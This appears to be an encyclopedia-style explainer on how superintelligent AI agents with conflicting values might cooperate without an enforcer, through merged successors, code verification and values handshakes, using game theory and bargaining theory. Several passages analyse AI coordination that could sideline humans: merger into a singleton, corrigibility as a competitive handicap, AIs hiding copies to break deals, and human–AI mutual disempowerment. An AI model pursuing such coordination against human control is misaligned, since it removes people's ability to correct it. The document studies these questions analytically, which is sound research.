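# Merged utility functions and mutually verified agreements as substitutes for central enforcement

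## Why would groups with different values need an enforcer at all?

Merged utility functions and mutually verified agreements are two proposed ways for powerful AI agents with different goals to cooperate without a central authority. People began working out these proposals around 2008, mostly on mailing lists and internet forums. The proposals draw heavily on game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and on the study of bargaining and war. The problem they address is much older than AI. Two parties can both want a deal and understand it perfectly, but still fail to make it because neither can trust the other to keep it.

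Suppose several groups have divided up the available resources, such as land, energy, computers, and perhaps whole star systems. Their values differ, and would still differ if every group had all the facts and as much time to reflect as it wanted. One group might want as many happy people as possible, while another might want a universe left mostly wild. Each group has a superintelligent agent that acts for it faithfully and is far better than any human at planning and prediction. More argument or intelligence won't make the groups want the same things, but they can make deals.

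In decision theory, a utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When an agent isn't sure where an action will lead, it multiplies each possible outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results to get the action's expected utility. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility. A fair coin flip between outcomes with utilities of 10 and 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers it to a certain outcome with a utility of 4.

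An outcome is Pareto optimal when no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. The fallback outcome, which bargaining theory calls the disagreement point, is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, whether that means each managing its own resources or going to war. No sensible party accepts a deal that is worse for it than the fallback. A Nash equilibrium, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry defines it, is an outcome in which no party would have gained by changing only its own move. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it.

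### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a bad equilibrium, dates from early 1950, when the researchers Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. In the one-shot version, two players, A and B, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

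| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual names for the payoffs: 5 is the temptation, 3 the reward, 1 the punishment and 0 the sucker's payoff.

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for A whatever B does, so defection dominates cooperation. The same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium and the only one of its four outcomes that isn't Pareto optimal.

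Talking it over first doesn't help, because a promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs in the table. Greater intelligence doesn't help either, because neither player has made a mistake. A superintelligent agent would only reach the same answer faster. But the reasoning assumes that A's choice has no influence on B's, and the proposals in which agents read each other's code challenge that assumption.

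In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use the same payoffs multiplied by a thousand to model humans facing AI systems with conflicting goals. Each side can "attack", meaning try to permanently disempower the other, or "ignore". If both ignore, they get 3,000 each, but each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs.

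Parties usually escape such a trap by signing a contract that a court will enforce. Salib and Goldstein point out that this fails for a pact not to destroy one another, because if one side broke it, there would be nobody left to sue. Parties that together hold everything have the same problem, since no ordinary court could enforce the agreements that matter most to them.

### Hobbes's answer

The classic response is to create a sovereign, a power greater than a court. Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others, so nobody can be safe by their own strength alone. Promises don't make them safe either, since "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words" (Part II). A small alliance fails because a few extra fighters on the other side can be enough to defeat it, and a large crowd fails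 if each member follows their own judgement. Hobbes's remedy was for everyone to hand the right of governing themselves to one person or assembly, on condition that everyone else did the same. This sovereign would then be strong enough to frighten them all into keeping the peace.

Such an enforcer, here called a guardian, is a central power strong enough to make every party keep its agreements. Suppose a guardian takes 3 points from anyone who defects in the table above. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 2 instead of 5, which is worse than the 3 for cooperating. Defecting against a defector brings −2, which is worse than the 0 for cooperating. Cooperation therefore dominates, and the guardian never has to punish anyone. Any penalty above 2 would be enough if every defector were caught. If only half were caught, the penalty would have to be above 4.

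An enforcer strong enough to punish every party could also rob them all, so it matters a great deal whose values it has. If it belongs to one of the groups, the others have lost. If it's supposed to be neutral, somebody has to build it and everybody else has to believe it's neutral. Hobbes assumed that people are roughly equal in power, which may not hold among superintelligent agents. An agent far more powerful than the rest could become sovereign without a covenant, by conquest, which Hobbes counted as one of the two routes to sovereign power.

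### Bargaining and enforcement

Making a deal work requires both bargaining and enforcement, which are separate tasks. Bargaining means choosing which mutually beneficial outcome to aim for. Enforcement means making sure the parties do what they agreed to.

In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni defines a bargaining problem as a situation in which several agents have different preferences over Pareto-efficient outcomes. When two people divide $100, for example, every split that uses all the money is Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality doesn't determine whether they should choose 50–50 or 90–10. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the problem is almost entirely enforcement. Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, is the obvious target, since even a fair coin flip to decide who cooperates while the other defects would give each only 2.5 on average.

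It is debatable whether bargaining or enforcement causes more trouble among humans. In a 2019 online discussion about coordination between AIs, one participant blamed bargaining, citing two children fighting over a toy, a married couple arguing about the dishes, and war. The computer engineer Wei Dai thought enforcement was usually the bigger obstacle. He pointed out that large companies lose a great deal to shirking, infighting and empire-building, and no one can enforce a deal in which everybody agrees to stop. He also suggested that academics reward each other for publishing papers, rather than for working on the most important problems, because only the deal about papers is easy to enforce. These anecdotes don't settle much, though Dai had a stronger argument about war.

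The other participant had reasoned that war happens only when the two sides lack common knowledge of who would win. If they had it, they would go straight to the result without fighting. Dai replied with an example in which both sides know that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and that a war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die and agree that A takes over B on nine of the faces and B stays independent on the tenth. The odds would be the same as in a war, and each side would save $1 trillion.

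Without enforcement, A can still go to war if it loses the roll, and it wins that war nine times out of ten. B's chance of being taken over is therefore 0.9 from the die plus 0.1 × 0.9 from the war, or 0.99.

Dai put no value on the prize, but supplying one makes the consequences plain. Say that control of B is worth $20 trillion to either side. The expected results, in trillions of dollars, are then:

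| | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| War at once | 17 | 1 |
| Die roll that A honours | 18 | 2 |
| Die roll, with A attacking if it loses | 19.7 | 0.1 |

Both sides would rather roll and honour the result than go to war. But A would gain by attacking if it lost the roll. B can see that in advance, so it does better by refusing to roll and fighting at once. They therefore fight even though both know the odds, and each ends up a trillion dollars worse off than it needed to be. Dai also considered a version in which B surrenders without a roll in exchange for compensation for its lost one-in-ten chance. That fails too, because once A controls B, it can take the compensation back.

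### Why rational parties fight

In political science, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) had already asked why rational states ever go to war, given that war destroys things both sides value. Suppose two states dispute $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and that each has an even chance of winning. War is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if A would win with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as shares of the prize, then both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

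The lack of a central authority therefore explains very little about why states fight. Nothing stops them from going to war, but they still need a reason to choose war over a settlement with smaller losses. That reason is missing from Hobbes's argument, and Fearon found three candidates for it.

One is private information that each side has a motive to lie about. If both states in the $100 dispute feel sure of victory, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy them both. They could correct the error by sharing facts honestly, but each side gains from looking stronger than it is, so neither believes the other. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies but couldn't usefully share it, since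 the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and revealing the plan of attack might have ruined the plan.

Another is the commitment problem, where both sides would prefer a bargain to fighting but at least one would have a reason to break it. Fearon's illustration is a pair of gunslingers without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, yet each prefers peace to an open gunfight. Suppose whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.7, and each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of the prize in a fight. Striking first is then worth 0.6 of the prize to either side, and no division gives both 0.6. Repeated encounters don't make the deal hold, because a dead victim can't retaliate.

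Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often this extreme in practice, and thought that shifts in power over time mattered more. Suppose states A and B dispute a prize that yields 1 unit of income a year. Both value each year's income at 0.9 times the previous year's, so holding the prize forever is worth 10. A's chance of winning a war is 0.5 today and will be 0.8 from next year on. A war costs B 1 unit. If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If B keeps the peace, A can offer it at most all of this year's income, which is 1. From next year A will be strong enough to leave B with only what a war would then be worth to it, 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, which is worth 0.9 today. Peace is worth at most 1.9 to B, so B attacks. A would gladly promise B a larger share in later years, but it has no way to commit itself to keeping that promise once it is stronger.

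In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects power shifts to be an especially bad problem between humans and AI systems, because the AI systems' abilities may grow quickly and in jumps. A treaty limiting how far an AI may improve itself doesn't solve this, because any compromise that allows some improvement also allows some shift in power. Two superintelligent agents improving at different speeds would face the same problem.

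Fearon's remaining candidate is the indivisible stake, such as which prince gets the Spanish throne. He found this the least convincing of the three, because states can usually offer money or link one issue to another, and they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems, not a separate cause. A lottery like Dai's die can divide any prize into chances, but it only works if the loser accepts the result.

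That leaves private information and commitment. A guardian directly solves only the commitment problem. It could forbid a war over who is stronger, but it wouldn't by itself reveal which side was bluffing.

### Three replacements for a guardian

If parties need a guardian because they can't bind themselves, then anything else that binds them should serve as well. There are three main proposals:

- **Merger.** The parties jointly build one new agent that pursues a combination of their values, and hand all their resources over to it.
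- **Reading each other's code.** Each agent inspects the program that the other will run, and cooperates if it finds that the other will cooperate too.
- **Self-enforcing agreements.** The parties stay separate and choose terms that each prefers to keep, given what would follow if it broke them, for example because they will deal with each other again.

The clearest starting point for merger is Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), which compared two AIs to two corporations that can either trade or combine. The costs of trading it listed included contract enforcement, bargaining, and opportunities missed because one side knows something the other doesn't. When someone later objected that merging doesn't make bargaining easier, Dai agreed, saying that the aim was to "eliminate courts, not bargaining" and that a scheme to remove both might be too ambitious.

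Serious conflict could remain even if AIs didn't need courts to enforce their agreements. DiGiovanni's June 2026 post *A high-level model of AI bargaining* assumes that AIs can make fully credible commitments and have no private information of the kind Fearon describes. Even so, one agent may lock in a demand for 50% of a resource while the other locks in a demand for 70%. Bargaining then fails, and each falls back on its outside option, which may be to leave the resource alone or to start a conflict. Better enforcement wouldn't have helped, because they never reached an agreement to enforce.

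## How would two agents merge into one?

When two companies merge, they avoid some of the costs of trading with each other, but their agency costs increase. These costs arise because managers have their own interests, so the owners have to pay somebody to watch them for as long as the company lasts.

Dai thought two AIs might be able to merge by building a successor that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions. They would only need to check the successor once, while building it, which Dai expected to be much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running. Suppose trading uses 5 units of the two AIs' resources a year, while building and checking a successor uses 200. Merging would start to save resources overall after 40 years, which is a short time for agents whose plans involve whole star systems.

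A single check is enough only if the successor keeps its original values. It would probably improve its own code, and to manage several star systems it would have to run a copy in each, since signals between them would take years. If the copies' goals drifted apart, agency costs would come back.

Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals. He also considered minds that can't merge but can modify themselves. They could all adopt the same combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify that each had done so. Groups formed this way could combine into larger ones until only two remained. No third party would then be left to verify the final step, so the process might stop short of a singleton.

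### From proposal to shutdown

Dai posted "trade or merge?" on 16 July 2008, two days after a message headed "prove your source code", according to the online bibliography *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. The two subjects are closely related. Tim Freeman, who wrote on the same mailing list, proposed a way for an AI to prove to an unfamiliar AI what code it runs. Both AIs watch the construction of a new machine that will replace the first AI, and see which code goes into it. The old AI then transfers its resources to the new machine and shuts down.

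Two AIs could use the same method to merge. Dai called the technology "secure joint construction", and described a procedure with these steps:

1. A proposes a joint decision procedure, B makes a counter-proposal, and they bargain until they agree on one.
2. They build a new AI together, each monitoring the construction.
3. Each satisfies itself that the new AI really runs the agreed procedure.
4. Each transfers all its resources to the new AI.
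5. A and B shut down.

Dai proposed a clause in the successor's design to protect an agent that hands over everything when the other doesn't. If only one agent transfers, the successor acts exactly as that agent would have acted. It carries out the cooperative plan only if both transfer.

Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, where mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1 each, the clause gives these results:

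| | B transfers | B keeps its resources |
|---|---|---|
| **A transfers** | The successor carries out the deal: 3, 3 | The successor acts as A would: 1, 1 |
| **A keeps its resources** | The successor acts as B would: 1, 1 | The successor controls nothing: 1, 1 |

If A transfers its resources and B cheats, B faces an opponent with A's resources, values and readiness to defect. A has lost only its share of the resources spent on construction, and B has gained nothing. The order of the transfers doesn't matter, because if A goes first, the successor behaves like A until B's resources arrive.

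A half-finished transfer is harder to handle. Suppose each party owns 100 star systems, and the successor has received all of A's but only 60 of B's. If the successor treats this as a failure by B and acts as A would with everything it holds, B is left with 40 systems against an opponent with 160. B would foresee that risk and might never begin the transfer. But if the successor accepts 60 as enough and starts the cooperative plan, B can benefit from the deal while keeping 40 systems it could use to overturn it.

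The parties could fix this by adding to the clause. For example, the successor could manage each side's contribution as that side would have until everything had arrived, so that a stalled transfer would not change the balance between them. Or the parties could take turns handing over one system at a time, so that neither was ever far ahead. Either way, the successor would still need to know that B had no hidden systems and no hidden copy of itself.

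The clause also makes it harder for A to keep its strategy secret. To act exactly as A would, the successor needs A's way of making decisions, and B can inspect the successor before either agent transfers anything. If B then rejects the merger, it may have learned how A would fight. In Fearon's example, Japanese generals kept quiet about their strength in 1904 partly to avoid revealing that kind of information.

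Merging also requires agents that are willing to stop existing. An AI that cares only about paperclips has no reason to object if its successor will make more of them. An agent that values its own survival might refuse, and most humans surely would.

### The construction-service game

One of Dai's readers wanted a more rigorous model, such as a tournament that could be written in Python, with two small programs that would merge. He feared that without one he would make mistakes nobody would notice. Dai responded with a game built around a "joint secure construction service".

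Each player sends the service a program as a string of text. The service builds one machine for each distinct string, so two players who send the same string share a machine. Each player then decides whether to transfer its resources to its machine. If it does, the machine makes that player's moves. Finally, the machines and any players who kept their resources play an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

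Consider a program S that cooperates if every player submitted S and transferred, and otherwise defects. If A and B both submit S and transfer, one machine makes both moves and each player gets 3. To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose A sticks to the plan and B looks for something better:

- B submits S but keeps its resources. The machine now makes only A's move, and it defects. B gets 1 if it defects too and 0 if it cooperates.
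- B submits a different program and transfers to the machine that runs it. There are now two machines. A's machine defects, so B's machine can get at most 1.
- B submits a different program and keeps its resources. A's machine defects again, and B gets at most 1.

Every alternative leaves B with at most 1 instead of 3, and the same is true for A, so neither gains by changing only its own plan. Once both have submitted S, transferring is never worse than keeping. If the other player transfers, transferring yields 3 instead of at most 1. If the other player doesn't, the machine defects for the player who transferred, as that player would have done anyway.

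But the game has many other equilibria. For example, a program could cooperate for both players 70% of the time, and defect for A while cooperating for B the other 30%. If both submit it and transfer, A expects 3.6 and B expects 2.1. If the program also defects whenever someone fails to take part, B can't do better by backing out, since that would bring at most 1. B would rather they had both chosen S, but it can't get that result by changing only its own string. So although the service can enforce a deal, the players still have to bargain over which one. If A insists on one program and B on the other, the service builds two machines, both defect, and each player gets 1.

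Dai's reader had also asked for an example without "source-code equality tricks", meaning programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. The game doesn't really provide one, because the service, instead of the programs, has to check whether the two strings are identical.

The service must also build exactly what the players asked for, and the machine must have correct information about who has transferred. A dishonest service could secretly build a machine that defects for A and cooperates for B, giving A 5 and B 0. An honest merger is worth 3 to B and refusing is worth only 1, so B should still take part as long as the chance of such a fraud is below two-thirds. But if being cheated meant destruction, with a payoff of −100 instead of 0, B should refuse whenever the chance of fraud was above about 2%.

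Dai acknowledged that the necessary technology was "being assumed into existence". In the five-step procedure, two AIs watch each other build, without any outside service. The game shows that neither would have a reason to cheat if the watching worked, but it leaves open whether such verification is possible.

### Is merging different from proving one's code?

Freeman's method ends with a new machine that has taken over A's resources and runs code that B has seen. To turn this into a merger, B only has to transfer its own resources to the same machine and shut down as well. Dai therefore argued that the two proposals need the same underlying technology. He also thought that any cooperation possible between AIs that know each other's code would be possible through a merger, and vice versa.

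If A and B rebuild themselves separately, each watching the other, and both new machines run the same joint decision procedure, they will carry out a single plan with their pooled resources, much as one machine in two places would. One commenter asked what was gained by calling this "one node" instead of two. Dai replied by imagining two people who program a robot together, give it everything they own, and then die. It would be odd to say that the two people were already a single system before they built the robot.

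Dai preferred one successor because it made the safety of the transfer easier to see. With two rebuilt agents, one may have to go first, and messages between them can arrive late or not at all. But two machines might suit distant parties better. A commenter pointed out that rebuilding under supervision could take a lot of resources, or even be impossible, for AIs separated by light-years, since somebody has to be there to watch.

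The equivalence is plausible but unproven. It depends on both sides being willing to rebuild themselves, and it covers only which deals they can enforce, not everything that might matter to them. Two agents that have proved to each other what code they run can keep separate values and part after a limited deal. After a full merger, the original agents no longer exist and their successor holds everything they had, which raises the question of whether it has become a guardian itself.

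### Paperclips and thumbtacks

The best-known version of the idea comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. *The Hour I First Believed*, an essay mostly about God that he posted on April Fools' Day 2018, includes a story about two AIs that eventually meet. Humans build one whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build another whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks.

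If the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI fought, each would risk annihilation, and both would divert resources to weapons that could have become paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might end up too weak to resist a third party, and a desperate loser might even destroy the universe. Both AIs can also predict the odds without fighting. If the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, they can agree on the design of a child superintelligence that wants paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix", and both replace their own programming with it. Alexander called this a values handshake.

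Alexander thought two AIs would use the universe better by merging than by dividing it under a peace treaty. Suppose one planet can produce 10 tonnes of paperclips or 4 of thumbtacks, and another can produce 4 of paperclips or 10 of thumbtacks. If each AI takes half of each planet, they make 7 tonnes of each product. A merged AI can use each planet for the product it makes more of, and so make 10 tonnes of each. Separate AIs could get the same result by swapping land, but they would have to negotiate the swap and trust each other to honour it.

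The other advantage Alexander gave is that a merged AI can present a united front to outsiders. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* applied this to the United States and China. If the two countries jointly built one superintelligence with agreed goals, the result would essentially be a values handshake, and they would be better placed to deal with any alien civilisations. The commenter said this matters if doubling a power's resources more than doubles its military strength, and put the chance of that above 50%. Another commenter would have preferred the two countries to agree not to build a superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to make one safely. Because the parties here are governments, humans would have to do the checking that Dai gave to AIs.

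Alexander had already used the term in *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a short story he wrote around 2012 and reposted in 2017. In the story, a newly created superintelligence fears that an older one will wipe it out. If two such AIs don't know which of them is stronger, both can gain by promising that the stronger will protect the weaker one's values. Each exchanges a 50% chance of annihilation for near-certainty that its values will survive in a compromise.

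A reader of the story objected that this only appeals to an AI with diminishing returns, meaning one that cares less about each extra paperclip the more it has. An AI that values every paperclip equally would prefer a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half. That does weaken the argument from safety, but the argument from waste survives it. Suppose the odds are 60–40 and a war would destroy a tenth of the universe. Fighting is then worth 54% of the universe to the paperclip AI and 36% to the thumbtack AI. A merger that devoted 60% of the universe to paperclips and 40% to thumbtacks would be better for both, even with no diminishing returns. (Whether giving the two goals weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would actually produce that division is a separate problem.)

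*The Hour I First Believed* explains why two AIs might want to merge, but it assumes they trust each other and says little about how they could do so safely. If the paperclip AI rewrote itself first, the thumbtack AI could keep its old programming while its rival now cared about thumbtacks too. Preventing this would require something like Dai's transfer clause.

### Would AIs have values they could merge?

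Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, the post that led to the 2019 discussion of war and die rolls. A critic there questioned the assumption that AIs will have explicit utility functions. Even an AI that behaves as if it were maximising something may have its values encoded in a neural network in a form that is very hard to write down, which would leave the merging agents without two formulas to average.

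Dai replied that the AIs could merge without writing anything down, by isolating the parts of their networks that encode their values and building a successor that maximises a weighted average of the two outputs. They would probably still have to look inside the networks to decide on the weights. If an AI's values were too entangled with the rest of it to separate, Dai expected it to lose out to AIs that were nearly as intelligent but had separable values, because those could merge and coordinate better.

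That last step assumes that separable AIs are possible, that they would be almost as capable as the others, and that they would appear before the entangled ones have taken everything. Even if the right part of each network could be isolated, a powerful successor would search for outcomes that score highly on both networks, and it might find strange ones that neither original AI would have wanted.

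Dai gave two more replies elsewhere. First, AIs that improve themselves may end up with explicit values anyway, since these are easier to protect against drift and manipulation. Second, AIs without utility functions could still negotiate over a successor whose values were a compromise, somewhat as two people do when they raise a child. The second reply seems stronger, because most of Dai's procedure doesn't depend on utility functions. One part of the transfer clause makes the successor act as A would, and this requires only a working copy of A. The cooperative part does require combining values in some way, but the parties could bargain over a detailed plan instead of a formula. Dai added that AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximisers, would find this easier, which he thought was bad news for humans.

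The same critic suggested that AIs might find coordination harder than humans do. People have bodies, so they can't easily hide from a government, while a program that can copy itself anywhere may break a deal and disappear. A merger avoids part of this problem because it doesn't rely on catching cheats afterwards. But copying makes the shutdown step harder to trust, because B could shut down in full view while another copy of it was running elsewhere.

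Dai argued more generally that AI designers can explore a far wider range of minds than biological evolution has, that some of those minds will be much better at coordinating than humans, and that competition will favour them. Another commenter answered that evolution often rewards organisms that benefit from cooperation without contributing to it. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to ensure that it was mutual. That answers the objection, but only if such a mechanism exists.

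Some AIs might be unable to merge because of how humans designed them. Dai's example was a corrigible AI, one that lets humans shut it down or change how it works. Such an AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible in the same way, since the successor would have to both accept and reject human control. Dai saw this as a competitive disadvantage for safe designs.

In a later debate, a sceptic argued that the ability to coordinate will grow gradually. He said that current AIs can't merge in the relevant sense, and he expected humans to hand over control when AIs were only modestly better than people at coordinating. Any concentration of power would then be slow enough for people to notice and reverse, and the problem of perfectly coordinated AIs could be left to smarter descendants. Dai pointed out that engineers already merge AI models by combining their networks' numerical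 weights, and that developers could also pool their data and computing power to train a new model. The sceptic replied that he had meant merging two agents into one that pursues both sets of values, and he doubted that combining weights reliably does this.

The sceptic was right about that distinction, since a model made from two others needn't pursue a compromise between their goals. But Dai also asked why current AIs' failure to perform a values handshake should be much evidence about future agents, and that question is harder to answer. Gradual progress could still end in merger. It would give people more warning, but they would need to be willing and able to act on it. Dai was also not sure that a solution would still be available once AIs were in control.

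## What would the merged agent maximise, and who sets the weights?

Dai's merged agent maximises a weighted average of the original utility functions, and the parties bargain over the weights before they build it. Suppose for now that the parties agree on how likely each outcome is and differ only in how much they want it.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The main argument for a weighted sum is the aggregation theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi was writing about a society and its members, but the theorem also applies to a successor and the parties that build it. It shows that the successor must rank its options by a weighted sum of the parties' utilities if two conditions hold. The first is that the successor and every party rank gambles by expected utility. The second is that the successor respects unanimity. If every party finds one gamble at least as good as another,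 the successor must too, and if at least one party also strictly prefers it, the successor must strictly prefer it.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little more than coin flips. Score each party's utility from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, and let the successor give 0 to the case where both parties get their worst. Now take an outcome that is worth *a* to A and *b* to B, and compare two gambles:

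- On heads both parties get their part of the outcome, and on tails both get their worst.
- On heads A gets its part while B gets its worst, and on tails it's the other way round.

In both gambles, A has an even chance of *a* or 0, and B has an even chance of *b* or 0. Neither party cares which gamble it faces, so the successor can't care either. The opening gamble is worth half the successor's value for the whole outcome. The alternative is worth half the value of A's part alone plus half the value of B's part alone. The value of the whole must therefore be the sum of the values of the parts. A's part alone must be worth a fixed multiple of *a*, called A's weight, because the successor has to agree with A about every gamble that changes nothing for B.

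The proof assumes that any result for A can be combined with any result for B. This is false when two agents want the same universe, because they can't both have all of it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that a version of the theorem holds without this assumption, but more than one set of weights may then fit.

The weights can also be found on a graph that plots every available option, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. The parties can mix any two options by flipping a coin, so the region of available points has no dents. A Pareto-optimal option lies on the region's outer edge, and a ruler can be laid against the edge there with the whole region on one side. The ruler's slope gives a pair of weights for which no other option scores higher.

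In the previous section's example, one planet can make 10 tonnes of paperclips or 4 of thumbtacks, and the other can make 4 of paperclips or 10 of thumbtacks. A successor that gives each tonne of paperclips a weight of 0.6 and each tonne of thumbtacks 0.4 will make paperclips on the first planet and thumbtacks on the second, producing 10 tonnes of each. Any paperclip weight between about 0.29 and 0.71 leads to the same plan. As soon as the weight passes 0.71, the successor uses both planets for paperclips.

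So for any Pareto-optimal outcome, there are weights that would justify it. The theorem doesn't help the parties choose the outcome, though, and the weights mean nothing until the parties have fixed a scale for their utilities. Nash (1950) pointed out in *The Bargaining Problem* that a utility function represents the same preferences if you multiply it by any positive number or add any constant. An AI that multiplied all its utilities by a thousand would make the same choices, but it would count a thousand times as much in an unweighted sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare directly adding different people's goods to adding lengths and masses. The parties have to agree on an exchange rate between their utilities, and that rate determines the outcome of the bargain.

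### The 60–40 mix

The obvious way to write Alexander's 60–40 mix as a utility function is 0.6P + 0.4T, where P and T are the shares of the universe that go to paperclips and thumbtacks.

If each AI values every extra share as much as the last, this formula gives the thumbtack AI nothing. T equals 1 − P, so the total is 0.4 + 0.2P, which is highest when P is 1. The thumbtack AI would do better by going to war, so it would refuse to merge. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would give the same result. With equal weights, every division scores 0.5, so the successor has no reason to choose one over another.

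There are at least three ways to repair the formula:

| What the successor does | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises 0.6P + 0.4T | 100% | 0% |
| Maximises 0.6√P + 0.4√T | 69% | 31% |
| Draws lots, then maximises one goal | 60% chance of everything | 40% chance of everything |
| Maximises P<sup>0.6</sup> × T<sup>0.4</sup> | 60% | 40% |

The square roots represent diminishing returns, which make the maximum of a weighted sum a division of the universe, though not one in proportion to the weights. Whether returns diminish depends on what the parties value, so they can't rely on this fix.

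A lottery works even when returns are constant, because an AI with linear utility values a 60% chance of the whole universe the same as a guaranteed 60% of it.

The last fix is a weighted Nash product, or geometric aggregation. It gives 60–40 because its maximum is where 0.6/P equals 0.4/T. It also solves the scale problem, since doubling all of one party's utilities multiplies every option's score by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. The ranking still depends on the zero point and the exponents chosen.

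However, the product conflicts with ordinary expected utility. Suppose the successor can make only paperclips or only thumbtacks. Either choice gives one party 0, so the product is 0. A 60–40 lottery between them gives expected shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and a product of about 0.51. A successor that multiplies expected utilities therefore strictly prefers the lottery to either outcome. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* treats this preference for mixed strategies as crucial to the benefits of the approach. But after the draw, the product is 0 again and the successor would want to redraw, so it needs some way to commit to the result.

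### When each side needs most of the universe

Less than two months after proposing mergers, Dai noticed a case where the weighted sum fails even more plainly (*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, 2008). One AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they split the universe equally or fight a ruinous war.

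Suppose a successor would have a 95% chance of reaching the paperclip target if it tried, and a 94% chance of reaching the staple target. With equal weights it pursues paperclips, and the staple AI gets nothing. A fair coin flip between the two goals would give the AIs success chances of 47.5% and 47%, but the successor would score that at 0.945, below the 0.95 for paperclips alone. Under standard decision theory, a mixture of two options can never be better than both. If the staple AI knows this before the merger, it won't agree. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational one but agree to merge into an "irrational" one. He thought the definition of rationality might need to expand to cover agents that act for groups.

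A commenter later offered a simple fix. Both AIs hand over their power, the joint machinery flips a coin that both trust, and the successor then adopts one of the two goals and becomes an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. The handover has to come before the flip, because an AI that lost while it still held its resources could back out, like the country that attacks after losing Dai's die roll.

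The coin doesn't have to be fair. If war would give each AI a 35% chance of reaching its target, both would gain from any coin that landed on paperclips between about 37% and 63% of the time, so they would still have to bargain over the odds.

Vladimir Slepnev, another participant in these discussions, extended the fix into a general recipe for reaching any Pareto-optimal outcome:

1. Use weighted sums, which reach all the corners of the frontier on the graph.
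2. Add tie-breakers, such as "maximise A's utility plus B's, and among equals choose what A likes best".
3. Let the merging process choose at random among rules of this kind.

Another commenter doubted that tie-breakers were necessary, since any point on a flat stretch is a mixture of the corners at its ends. Slepnev was thinking of a frontier that curves smoothly into a straight line. The point where the curve meets the line is not a corner, and under the weights that make it optimal, every other point on the line is also optimal. He accepted that this might not matter if there were a finite number of options.

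Slepnev proposed that the parties bargain over a probability distribution and draw the weights from it, instead of bargaining over the weights themselves. When two AIs with linear utility functions divide a universe, only equal weights leave any room for compromise, however strong each side is. The stronger party therefore gets its advantage through better odds in the lottery.

### Choosing the weights

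Nash tried to work out what two equally skilled, rational bargainers would agree to. He set each side's utility from no deal at zero and required a solution to meet four conditions. It should be Pareto optimal, and it shouldn't depend on the scale of either side's utility. If the situation is symmetric, both sides should gain equally. And if the parties would choose a deal from a large set, they should still choose it when some of the other options are removed. The only rule that satisfies all four conditions is to maximise the product of the two gains.

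To prove it, Nash rescaled the utilities so that the deal with the highest product gives each side a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some mix of that deal and the highest-product deal would have an even higher product. Nash then enlarged the set of deals to a symmetric square with one edge along that limit. Within the square, symmetry and Pareto optimality require the deal that gives each side 1. Removing the added deals can't change the choice.

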